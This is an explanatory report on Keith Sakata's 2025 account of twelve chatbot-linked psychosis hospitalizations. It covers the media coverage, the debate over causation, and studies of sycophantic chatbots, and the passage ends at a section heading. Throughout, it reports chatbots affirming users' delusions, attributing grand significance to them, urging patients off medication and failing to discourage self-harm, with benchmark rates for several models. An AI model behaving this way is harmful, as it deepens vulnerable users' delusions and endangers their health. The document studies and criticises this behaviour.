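# Keith Sakata's 2025 report of twelve psychosis hospitalizations linked to chatbots

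## What Sakata reported and how the press carried it

On 11 August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wrote on the social network X that he had seen twelve people hospitalized that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI". By AI he meant chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The thread spread quickly and helped popularize the phrase "AI psychosis", an unofficial name for psychosis or delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Over the next four and a half months newspapers, magazines, a radio programme and a medical news site featured Sakata, and most repeated the number twelve.

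Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganized thinking. It is a set of symptoms, not a single illness. Drug use, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and conditions such as schizophrenia can all cause it, as Sakata explained in The Washington Post's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite contrary evidence and that their culture does not share, so belief in the ordinary teachings of a religion does not count as a symptom.

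Chatbots such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse with users. They run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text. They also tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong. Sakata's explanation of how a chatbot can feed a delusion relies heavily on this tendency.

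"AI psychosis" is less precise than any of these terms. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it both to people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and to people whose existing delusions deepen, and adds that it is not a clinical diagnosis. These two situations are quite different, and much of the confusion over Sakata's twelve patients comes from treating them as the same.

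Stories of this kind were already in the news by the summer of 2025. The technology site Futurism had investigated dozens of cases, and Harrison Dupré, in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, listed divorce, homelessness, involuntary commitment, jail and death among the consequences. On 23 July Wilkins (2025), in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, covered the apparent breakdown of a prominent OpenAI investor under a headline that included "psychotic episodes". In early August OpenAI itself conceded that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. Sakata added a count of patients he had treated himself. The subject and vocabulary were already in the press, and he was not the first psychiatrist to speak up (Futurism called him "yet another" in a picture caption).

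### The thread of 11 August

The thread opened with the count of twelve hospitalizations and the words "because of AI". Sakata then explained psychosis to a lay audience as a break from "shared reality" and sketched a theory of why chatbots might encourage such a break. In this theory, the brain guesses at reality, checks the guess and updates its beliefs, and in psychosis the updating fails.

Later in the thread, he took back much of his opening. He wrote that AI is not known to cause psychosis, and that linking chatbots to a break with reality does not mean they caused it. In his patients, the chatbot had been one factor among several, alongside "sleep loss, drugs, mood episodes". He summarized this as "AI was the trigger, but not the gun," a line that nearly everyone who discussed the thread remembered.

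In psychiatry, a trigger is something that sets off an episode in a person who was already vulnerable. On that reading, some of the twelve might have become psychotic anyway, a few months later or after some other strain, and the chatbot changed the timing or severity. That is a much weaker claim than "because of AI" suggests to an ordinary reader, but it is still causal, because it implies that without the chatbot the episode would not have happened when it did. Clinicians later argued over how much of this Sakata could justifiably claim.

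Sakata also wrote in the thread that it was an "uncomfortable truth" that "we're all vulnerable", because intuition and abstract thinking, the traits that make people brilliant, can also lead to psychosis. If everyone is vulnerable, the phrase "already vulnerable" excludes nobody, and his line about the trigger and the gun is much less reassuring. In later interviews he talked far more about specific risk factors such as drink, drugs and poor sleep.

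Sakata ended by writing that AI agents would soon know people better than their friends do, and that technology companies faced "a brutal choice": keep users happy, even if that meant reinforcing false beliefs, or risk losing them.

### The twelve patients

The public details about the patients are scattered across interviews Sakata gave between August and December 2025 and an essay he wrote for Business Insider.

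All twelve inpatients had severe psychotic symptoms and had been medically screened before psychiatric admission, according to *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, an interview that the policy newsletter Slow Boring ran in August. Such screening looks for a physical cause, like an infection or a drug, that would need separate treatment. It makes the cases more reliable than self-reports in online forums. The cases are also at the severe end of whatever range exists, because someone who developed odd beliefs with a chatbot and then recovered without hospital care would never have reached Sakata's ward.

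*AI Psychosis*, a glossary entry by the Association of Health Care Journalists, summarizes what Sakata told the news site Mashable. The patients were isolated young and middle-aged adults. Some may have started with a complex problem or question they wanted to explore and developed delusions from there.

Sakata acknowledged in his Business Insider essay that "AI was not the only thing at play with these patients". Secondary sources quote his next sentence differently. Built In, a technology-careers site, gives it as "Maybe they had lost a job", followed by alcohol or stimulant use in recent days and underlying problems such as a mood disorder. Medscape's *AI Psychosis* (2025), an article for physicians that the blog Awesome Capital reposted on 23 December, has "Some had recently lost a job". Both also cite the essay carelessly, as Built In credits it to a psychiatrist called Kashmira Gander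 and Medscape places it in Futurism. The wording matters to anyone using the twelve cases as evidence, because the Medscape version reports that some of the patients had lost jobs, while the Built In version only gives examples of problems such a patient might have.

In other interviews, Slow Boring reports that many of the twelve had pre-existing risk factors, including mental illness, substance use, pregnancy and infection, and Medscape adds that stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before symptoms escalated. Neither outlet gives a figure for any single factor, only "many" and "some", so readers can't tell how many of the twelve, if any, had no risk factor besides chatbot use. That number matters because such patients would be the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI only triggers psychosis in people who were already close to it.

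The twelve patients had all used chatbots intensely. Slow Boring describes this use as recent and obsessive, and Medscape mentions hundreds of back-and-forth messages. The one conversation that Sakata has described in any detail was about quantum mechanics, and it "started out normally but eventually morphed into something almost religious". The patients have chatbot use in common because Sakata selected them for it, although Slow Boring more or less treats it as what connects twelve otherwise different people. If he had instead listed every patient who had slept badly for a week, they would all have had poor sleep in common, and some of the same people would presumably have been on both lists.

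Medscape puts more emphasis on how quickly symptoms worsened. In several cases they appeared to intensify over only a few days of sustained chatbot use, whereas a first episode of psychosis usually builds slowly. The article cites a Yale University study in which an average of about 22 months passed between the early changes and a full episode. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Yale figure runs from the first faint changes to the full illness, while Sakata's few days cover only the worsening of existing symptoms. A patient could fit both descriptions by changing slowly and unnoticed for a year or more, then worsening over a week of ChatGPT use. Medscape also does not report how many of the twelve patients were psychotic for the first time.

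Most of the patients told Sakata that they had been talking to chatbots. He told The Washington Post that they showed him transcripts on their phones and that one had brought a printout. In the remaining cases, relatives mentioned that the patient had used AI to work out a deeply held theory before the break with reality. Medscape reported that he also consulted roommates and outpatient clinicians.

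This is decent evidence by the standards of a busy ward. Psychiatrists depend on what families and other doctors tell them, since psychotic patients often can't describe the past month reliably, and a transcript is better than anyone's memory. There is little reason to doubt that the conversations took place and were strange, but it is harder to establish when the illness began. A person may have been typing at four in the morning because a manic episode had already started.

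Slow Boring also reports that the twelve were a relatively small fraction of the patients Sakata treats. He has not said how many he treats, so a rate cannot be calculated. In an interview of 13 August, the figure is said to cover his own caseload and not the whole hospital. The source for the interview is TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025), which reads like a machine's summary of a talk show and deserves only light trust. Either way, twelve is not a count for UCSF or for San Francisco. Other doctors on the same wards may have seen fewer or more such patients, or may not have asked them about chatbots.

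### Sakata's position and his work for technology companies

Most outlets introduced Sakata as a psychiatrist at UCSF, and Futurism called him a "research psychiatrist". Medscape was more exact, identifying him in December 2025 as a PGY-4 resident, a doctor in the fourth year of training after medical school. Residents are qualified physicians who treat patients under the supervision of senior colleagues. They do much of the daily work on a teaching hospital's wards, so they are well placed to notice when several new patients have been using chatbots. But Sakata was not a senior specialist reporting on a long career of comparable cases, as some readers may have assumed.

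He also worked with the industry he was warning about. Slow Boring reports that he advises on safety benchmarks and red-teams language models, trying to provoke bad replies so that developers can fix them. Medscape reports that he helps technology companies refine and evaluate how their models behave in mental health contexts. Only TBPN Digest reports that he advised Sunflower Sober, an addiction-recovery startup. Medscape's article lists no relevant financial relationships.

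It is hard to say whether this should make readers trust Sakata's account more or less. He had probably spent more time watching chatbots fail than most of his colleagues had, which makes his description of their behaviour more believable. But a person who helps companies make their models safer has some interest, at least professionally, in the problem being both real and fixable. His remedies do treat it as both. He told Slow Boring that nobody bans cars because of crashes, and that society adds seat belts and rules instead.

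### From the thread to the newspapers

Futurism covered the report within the week. Harrison Dupré's headline described the twelve patients as a "wave", but the article kept Sakata's caution about cause and the list of other factors. Sakata had written that AI "was" the trigger, but Futurism quoted him as writing that it "is". The change of tense makes a statement about twelve people in one city sound like a general rule.

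Rebecca Ruiz, a reporter at Mashable, had been thinking about a New York Times story on how very long conversations with ChatGPT can seed and reinforce delusions. The following week she came across Sakata's post. In an interview with Blum in *AI psychosis*, she recalled her reaction: "that's an important data point in this broader conversation". She called Sakata and wrote an explainer, in which she was careful to tell readers that experts do not believe AI by itself causes psychosis. Sakata told her that it can "supercharge" a person's vulnerabilities.

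Sakata made the same case in his own words in the Business Insider essay, and on 19 August The Washington Post included him in a general guide to the subject. The Post wrote that his twelve patients were hospitalized "following excessive time spent chatting with AI", which gives the order of events but leaves the cause open. He made his plainest denial later that month in Slow Boring, where he said that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis" but was "accelerating and intensifying the severity".

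Sakata's twelve patients then served as his credentials for commenting on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man he had never met. At the end of August, The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) reported that Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had killed his mother and himself after months in which ChatGPT endorsed his belief that people were plotting against him. Casiano (2025) relayed the story for Fox News on 29 August in *Former tech executive spoke with ChatGPT before killing mother in Connecticut murder-suicide*. The Journal asked Sakata to review Soelberg's social-media accounts, where Soelberg had posted hours of video of his chats. Sakata recognized common psychotic themes of persecution, messianic importance and government conspiracy.

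The CBC radio programme White Coat, Black Art used Sakata in a similar way. Its episode *The human face of 'AI psychosis'*, online by mid-September, paired his explanation with the experience of Allan Brooks, who had spent 300 hours over three weeks in a spiralling exchange with ChatGPT that began with a question about pi. On 18 September, Robert Hart opened an article in Wired with psychiatric hospitals in general, then turned immediately to Sakata's twelve patients and wrote that AI had "played a significant role in their psychotic episodes". The headline, *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, disputed the label. Within days, O'Toole's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (2025) quoted the passage on the American Dialect Society's mailing list as an example of a new term.

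Medscape followed in December with a long article for physicians, and The Wall Street Journal returned to the subject on 27 December with a report on doctors who link chatbots to psychosis.

### How "trigger" became "AI-induced"

The reporters who interviewed Sakata mostly stayed close to his claims. Their phrases "following", "played a significant role" and, in the Journal's Soelberg story, emergencies "involving AI use" are all compatible with AI being a trigger. Stronger wording appears mainly in headlines and in articles based on other outlets' reporting.

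The opening sentence of *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases* (Zafar, 2025) fairly summarizes the thread by referring to patients "already predisposed to the condition", but the headline's phrase "AI-Induced Psychosis" does not. The magazine Dazed credited Sakata with the term "AI psychosis" and glossed it as something "AI-induced", though he had explicitly told Slow Boring that AI was not the cause. An article about the Journal's December report, kept on file by the AI Incident Database, describes Sakata as having treated twelve patients "hospitalized because of AI-induced psychosis", then immediately quotes him as saying that the technology "might not introduce the delusion".

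Doctors call psychosis "substance-induced" when they judge that a drug produced the symptoms, so a physician would read "AI-induced" as a finding about cause. Sakata had made no such finding. But he had written "because of AI" in the first line of the thread, which is the part that people share, so a journalist who read only that post had good reason to write "AI-induced".

The time frame also varied. In the thread, the twelve patients were from 2025, up to 11 August. By the end of that month the Journal wrote "over the past year", and Medscape wrote "over just a few months". The Journal's report of 27 December still gave twelve hospitalized patients, and added three whom Sakata had treated in an outpatient clinic. It is slightly strange that the inpatient count had not risen, since chatbot use grew through the autumn and Sakata was by then asking patients about it. Perhaps he had moved to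 a post with fewer admissions, or perhaps everybody, including Sakata, kept using the August figure because it was well known.

Sakata does not appear to have published the twelve cases in a medical journal. UCSF psychiatrists published a detailed case of a 26-year-old woman, *You're Not Crazy*, but Sakata is not among its authors. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* credits that case, and a planned study of patients' chat logs, to other members of the department. Sakata's observations entered the medical literature through newspapers. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), an early overview for psychiatrists printed in a German journal in October 2025, cites his opinion of the Soelberg case from The Wall Street Journal. Augustin writes that Sakata evaluated the chat transcripts, but the Journal had reported only that he reviewed Soelberg's social-media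 accounts, and said it never had the full chat log.

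## How, in Sakata's view, a chatbot reinforces a delusion

In interviews over the following weeks, Sakata expanded on his thread's theory of why a chatbot would make psychosis worse. In its strongest form, the theory is that people stay in touch with reality by correcting their wrong guesses, and that this correction fails in psychosis. A chatbot builds on whatever the user types, its training has made it agreeable, and it is available all night, when friends and relatives are asleep. So it agrees, perhaps hundreds of times, with a false belief that another person would have questioned, and the user already has trouble letting go of such beliefs. Harrison Dupré reported that Sakata compared the chatbot to a "hallucinatory mirror". Some parts of this theory have better evidence than others.

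### Guessing, checking and updating

Sakata's point about failed correction is a lay version of the prediction-error theory of delusions. The brain learns from prediction errors, which are mismatches between what a person expects and what happens. According to the theory, delusions arise when the brain signals these errors incorrectly.

*Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes a brain-imaging experiment that supports the idea. People with delusions due to schizophrenia and a comparison group without delusions learned to predict which foods would cause allergic reactions. As they learned, a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to prediction errors. In the comparison group, this region was much more active when a prediction was wrong than when it was right. The difference was smaller in the group with delusions,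 which may mean that wrong predictions surprised them less.

The theory involves updating too much as well as failing to update. According to *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, misfiring signals can direct learning to irrelevant events, so a person may update too much on them. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* reports both tendencies. In one experiment, people watched balls being drawn from an urn and judged whether it held 80% blue balls or 80% red. Deluded patients decided after significantly fewer balls than the comparison group. Once they hold a belief, however, such patients apparently need more contrary evidence to give it up. If so, a chatbot could do harm both by supplying striking "connections" while a belief is forming and by withholding contradiction afterwards.

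The prediction-error theory, which Sakata presented as fact, has reasonable support but is not settled. One review found the evidence broadly favourable but criticized several experiments by Corlett and Fletcher, two of the theory's proponents, who replied in *Delusions and prediction error* (2015). The main rival is the two-factor account, in which one fault explains what a delusion is about and another, usually a reasoning deficit, explains why the person keeps it. *A cognitive account of belief* treats the evidence for prediction error as still under discussion, but the evidence for a reasoning deficit is also disputed. Researchers developed the prediction-error theory mainly to explain schizophrenia, whereas Sakata's patients had a mixture of problems, including mood disorders and drug use.

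### Continuing the text

An LLM predicts each new piece of text from text that includes the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. In Sakata's example, the premise is "You're chosen". Once in the conversation, those words influence everything that comes after, and prediction itself involves no check on whether they are true.

This explains how a premise can persist, but not why a chatbot would accept it. When someone claims to be chosen, a chatbot could just as well reply with a worried question, and training largely determines which reply is more likely. In the Medscape article that Awesome Capital reposted, Sakata said that LLMs give the response "most statistically likely to keep the conversation going". This conflates predicting likely text with keeping a user talking, and a model needs extra training to do the second.

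Some evidence suggests that the conversation itself is the problem. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models criticized the claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. They pushed back when instructed to be honest, but drifted back to agreement within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line of conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. That would extend Sakata's point, because the chatbot's flattery would carry forward along with the user's premise. But Luthra has not tested this explanation, and ran most of the experiments on one model with small samples.

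### Training that rewards agreement

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a preference model, learns to predict which answer they will favour. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters favour agreement, the chatbot learns to agree. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) calls this sycophancy the primary mechanism linking LLM behaviour to the reinforcement of delusions.

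Sakata's evidence for this step is a study from the AI company Anthropic, which he dated to October 2024, though it came out a year earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologized for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

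To find out whether human ratings were responsible, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6%, and the raters also favored truthful answers.

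Another test used 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions, and a person deep in a delusion would presumably be less receptive to corrections of it.

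The study supports Sakata, but less strongly than his claim requires. Only some forms of sycophancy increased during the last stage of Claude 2's training, and some sycophancy was there before it, so ratings can't be the only source. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. In three sets of preference data, the favoured answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

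An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is a clearer example of what user approval can do. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

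The episode shows that user approval can make a chatbot behave worse, and that tests based on approval may miss the problem. The faulty version can't explain much of what Sakata saw, because it was in use for less than a week and his twelve patients were admitted over more than seven months.

### A partner who never pushes back

People with odd ideas have always been able to find someone who agrees with them, but Sakata told Slow Boring that a chatbot's constancy is new: "It's 24/7, and it tells you exactly what you want to hear." He compared the result to folie à deux, French for "madness of two", in which two people in close contact share a delusion. As he described it, both have early delusions and reinforce each other's. Researchers were already making the comparison, and a July 2025 paper was titled "Technological folie à deux".

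Each message from the user gives the chatbot more delusional text to continue, and each reply seems to confirm the delusion, which can become more elaborate than what either side first wrote. A television that seems to send secret messages can't do this, because it doesn't answer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reported on psychiatrists in London and Germany who call the process an "amplification spiral". They attribute it to the way chatbots combine mirroring a user's way of speaking, personalizing replies and avoiding contradiction.

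The comparison to folie à deux also fails because a chatbot has no delusion to share, at least in the psychiatric sense. It is perhaps closer to a "yes-man" than to a "fellow patient". Luthra found that a chatbot may criticize the same belief when asked about it separately, whereas a human partner holds the belief even when apart from the other person. However, a human partner also gets tired, has other relationships and may come to doubt the belief.

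### How agreement can pass for evidence

A made-up example shows how much empty agreement can strengthen a belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he has been chosen for a secret mission, or odds of 1 to 999. Each time he asks a chatbot and it agrees, he doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 999, or about 3%. After ten they are 1,024 to 999, or about 51%, so he thinks the mission is slightly more likely to be real than not. After twenty he would be 99.9% sure.

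His mistake is in the doubling. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, he should multiply the odds by this ratio:

chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false

A chatbot that always agrees is as likely to agree with a false belief as with a true one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999 however many times it agrees. Doubling the odds after each agreement would be right if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree with a true belief as with a false one, and if each agreement were independent of the last.

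*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument more fully in a computer simulation. A simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false answer and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and mentions one. A sycophantic chatbot picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion just stated. The user assumes every reply is impartial and multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of the answer it supports. Once replies supporting the false answer outnumber those supporting the true one by twelve, the user is more than 99% confident in the false answer.

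The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users reached that point with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users also helped, and warned users were safer with an extremely sycophantic chatbot than with a moderately sycophantic one, because extreme flattery is easier to detect.

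"Ideal" in the title means that the simulated users reason perfectly, but the unwarned user starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, much like the man with the secret mission. The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot, so the isolation that Sakata worries about is built into the model. The study had no human participants, and its result shows that the mechanism can work in principle, not how often it does.

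### Tests on real and simulated conversations

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *DelusionEval*. They collected chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, connected with chatbot use. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The team selected 589 stretches, usually of up to 20 messages, in which the chatbot had behaved badly. They replayed each stretch to newer models, generating a new reply after every user message. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours. Two of these, endorsing a delusion and attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, are especially close to Sakata's account.

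| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies attributing grand significance |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat logs | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% |

Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, while Grok 4.20 did so in more than half of its replies to much the same messages. This kind of sycophancy is therefore not an unavoidable result of predicting text, and Sakata's description of "chatbots" in general fits some products much better than others. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Even GPT-5.4 went along with mystical or metaphysical themes in 41.1% of the relevant replies.

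Sakata told Slow Boring that a chatbot will "hallucinate, too" if a person talks to it long enough, and the team's tests also found worse behaviour in long conversations. When the team put 350 earlier messages before the test conversation, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. An extra 100 messages raised its delusion-linked behaviour by about four percentage points. That increase remained after the team controlled for how much of this behaviour was already in the earlier replies, so Luthra's explanation probably doesn't fully account for it.

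The figures are better for comparing models than for estimating what happens in ordinary use. They come from 18 people and from passages the team chose because they were bad, and the automated judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time. An OpenAI model did best, and OpenAI helped fund the work and made the judge, though Google also helped fund it and its models did poorly. Because the test replays old messages, the user can't react to the new model's replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 simulated days of worsening psychosis and found four patterns of response, each harmful in its own way, so plain agreement may be only one of several problems.

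### Sakata's remedies

Sakata's simplest proposal is that doctors ask about AI use "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". Asking takes almost no effort, and it makes sense even if his theory is wrong, because a doctor may learn from a patient's chat history what the patient has come to believe. He advises families to keep up human relationships, watch for paranoia or disordered thinking, and call emergency services if someone is in acute danger.

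According to TBPN Digest, Sakata proposed that AI companies use a second AI to watch for strange conversations, such as increasingly incoherent exchanges that run to thousands of prompts, and step in with a reality check. Luthra's results give this idea some support, since a model new to a claim may judge it better than one that has spent hours agreeing with it. They also suggest that the effect of a single reality check would soon fade. A monitor as error-prone as the judge in *DelusionEval* would also raise a great many false alarms among hundreds of millions of users.

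He also thinks designers should find out why people use a product, plan for warning signs such as talk of self-harm, and direct users to therapists and other people rather than encourage more chatting. He admits that this is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may want anything from a recipe to someone to confide in.

He expects rules for AI to develop as they did for cars, after people have understood how the failures happen. He acknowledges that this is difficult because models change faster than researchers can study them. Moore and colleagues published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in August 2026, and by November Luthra was testing Haiku 5.5.

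## What clinicians and sceptics objected, and the replies

Most of the arguments over Sakata's report depend on what people mean by "cause". They used the word for at least four different claims, which differ in what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

| Claim | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|
| A chatbot makes a person with no vulnerability psychotic | The person would have stayed well |
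| A chatbot triggers an episode in a vulnerable person | This episode would not have happened, though another might have come later |
| A chatbot worsens or hastens an episode already under way | The episode would have been milder or slower |
| Heavy chatbot use is only a symptom | The illness would have been the same |

Sakata rejects the first claim. He told Slow Boring that people "come in with vulnerabilities". His line about the trigger and the gun implies the second claim, and "accelerating and intensifying" implies the third. He wrote "because of AI", so he can't think that heavy use is only a symptom. He may believe that chatbots triggered some of the twelve episodes and worsened others, but he hasn't said which.

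Sakata denies that AI causes psychosis, but one of his comparisons seems to imply that it does. He told Slow Boring that cigarettes don't give every smoker lung cancer but they raise the risk, and that "A.I. works the same way". Doctors say that smoking causes lung cancer, so if AI worked the same way, it would cause psychosis in the ordinary medical sense. Sakata presumably means only that chatbot use isn't enough by itself to cause psychosis.

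A chatbot can also trigger a psychotic episode without first reinforcing a delusion. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told the National Academy of Medicine that some people with schizophrenia stop their medication after a chatbot persuades them to, and their symptoms return. He thinks this is probably more common than the delusional spirals reported in the news.

### People with no known vulnerability

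Few clinicians defend the first claim. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in digital mental health, doubted it in Hart's *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (2025), which TIME published six days before Sakata's thread. He thought a chatbot was unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no genetic, social or other risk factors, but added that people may not know they are at risk. That makes the claim very hard to test, because if a healthy man becomes psychotic after two months with ChatGPT, anyone can say that he must have been vulnerable all along.

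*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes almost exactly this patient. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently agreed with him. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time.

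Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is about as strong as single-case evidence for the first claim can be, but it isn't conclusive, because a clean family history doesn't rule out a genetic risk. Girgis says many people carry mutations that neither parent had. He also puts the risk for the twin of someone with a psychotic disorder at about 45%. More than half of people with even this very high inherited risk therefore stay well, so other factors must also affect who falls ill.

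In The Lancet, Torous and two co-authors sort cases by whether the chatbot was the catalyst of the psychosis, an amplifier of it, a co-author of the patient's plans or the object of the delusion. Torous said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, an interview from April 2026, that catalyst cases are very rare. He first defined them as symptoms in a person with no history of psychosis, and later as illness in someone who "was not likely to develop" it. A student in the first weeks of schizophrenia would meet the first definition but not the second. Any count of catalyst cases therefore depends on which definition the researchers use. This includes the three cases that Vanderbilt University researchers found among 28 patients, as Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*.

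### The dispute on Hacker News

Within hours of Sakata's thread, readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, accused him of contradicting himself. One contrasted the opening words, "because of AI", with the seventh post, in which Sakata wrote that AI "UNMASKS" psychosis and doesn't cause it, and asked, "Which is it?" Another called the thread "engagement farming". Defenders said a first post is only a headline and told the critics to read the whole thread. One critic replied, in an exchange preserved on the mirror site frontpage, that the link on Hacker News was to a single post "that tries to steer opinions".

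Some readers offered a more careful defence by separating the illness from the hospital stay. One suggested that AI may not have caused the underlying psychosis but made it bad enough to put the patient in hospital. Another pointed out that a person can overdose on a drug without being addicted to it. This position is sensible, but it isn't quite what Sakata wrote. In his first post, "because of AI" most naturally goes with "losing touch with reality", which is what psychosis means.

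"Trigger" and "unmasks" are easier to reconcile. Running for a bus can trigger chest pain and so unmask heart disease that the runner has had for years. Similarly, in psychiatry's stress-vulnerability model, a predisposition and a stressful event together produce a psychotic episode. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) uses this model to describe chatbots as a new kind of stressor. On this view, a chatbot could trigger an episode and unmask the predisposition at the same time.

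"Unmask" and "trigger" don't fit every patient, though. Someone whose psychosis came from stimulants may have had no hidden illness to unmask. Sakata also wrote that AI unmasks psychosis "using whatever story your brain already knows", which could mean that the chatbot supplies only the theme of the delusion, in which case it isn't a trigger. Sakata's thread is consistent if "AI doesn't cause psychosis" is read charitably to mean that AI doesn't cause it alone.

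### Heavy use as a symptom

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who founded UCSF's AI in Mental Health Research Group, raises the more serious objection that some people may use chatbots more as an episode begins, and talk about their delusions while doing so. In *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (UCSF Magazine, fall 2026), he compares this to a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. If the same is true of chatbot use by Sakata's twelve patients, the transcripts on their phones record the illness but don't help explain it.

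Sarma offers this as one possibility. Another is that these people would have had an episode anyway and the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone without risk factors, but "we don't know for sure". His view is therefore closer to Sakata's than it first appears, although Sakata asserts that chatbots make episodes worse and Sarma thinks only that they might.

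The comparison with showers is limited because a chatbot can tell the patient that he has been chosen. A symptom can also worsen the illness that caused it. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a known illness well until a chatbot romance keeps them up all night, and who then sleeps less and withdraws from other people. Even if the late nights began as a symptom of mania, the lost sleep could make the mania worse, whatever the chatbot wrote.

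One way to test Sarma's idea is to see what happens when patients stop using the chatbot. If heavy use is only a symptom, stopping should make no difference. Torous expects that result in a person who is developing schizophrenia and has come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, and editor of Psychiatric News, says patients who stop seem to regain insight faster than people with other kinds of psychosis. His claim comes from *Psych News Special Report* (2025), a podcast in which two AI voices discuss his work from a script he checked. But patients often stop because they have gone into hospital, where they may also start medication and get sleep, so their recovery is weak evidence about the chatbot.

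Dated chat logs would help more, because they might show whether the strange ideas came before or after the heavy chatbot use. Sakata hasn't reported that order for his twelve patients. Sarma's group is asking UCSF patients for their chat logs, to compare with what doctors know about the patients' illness.

### The dispute over the name

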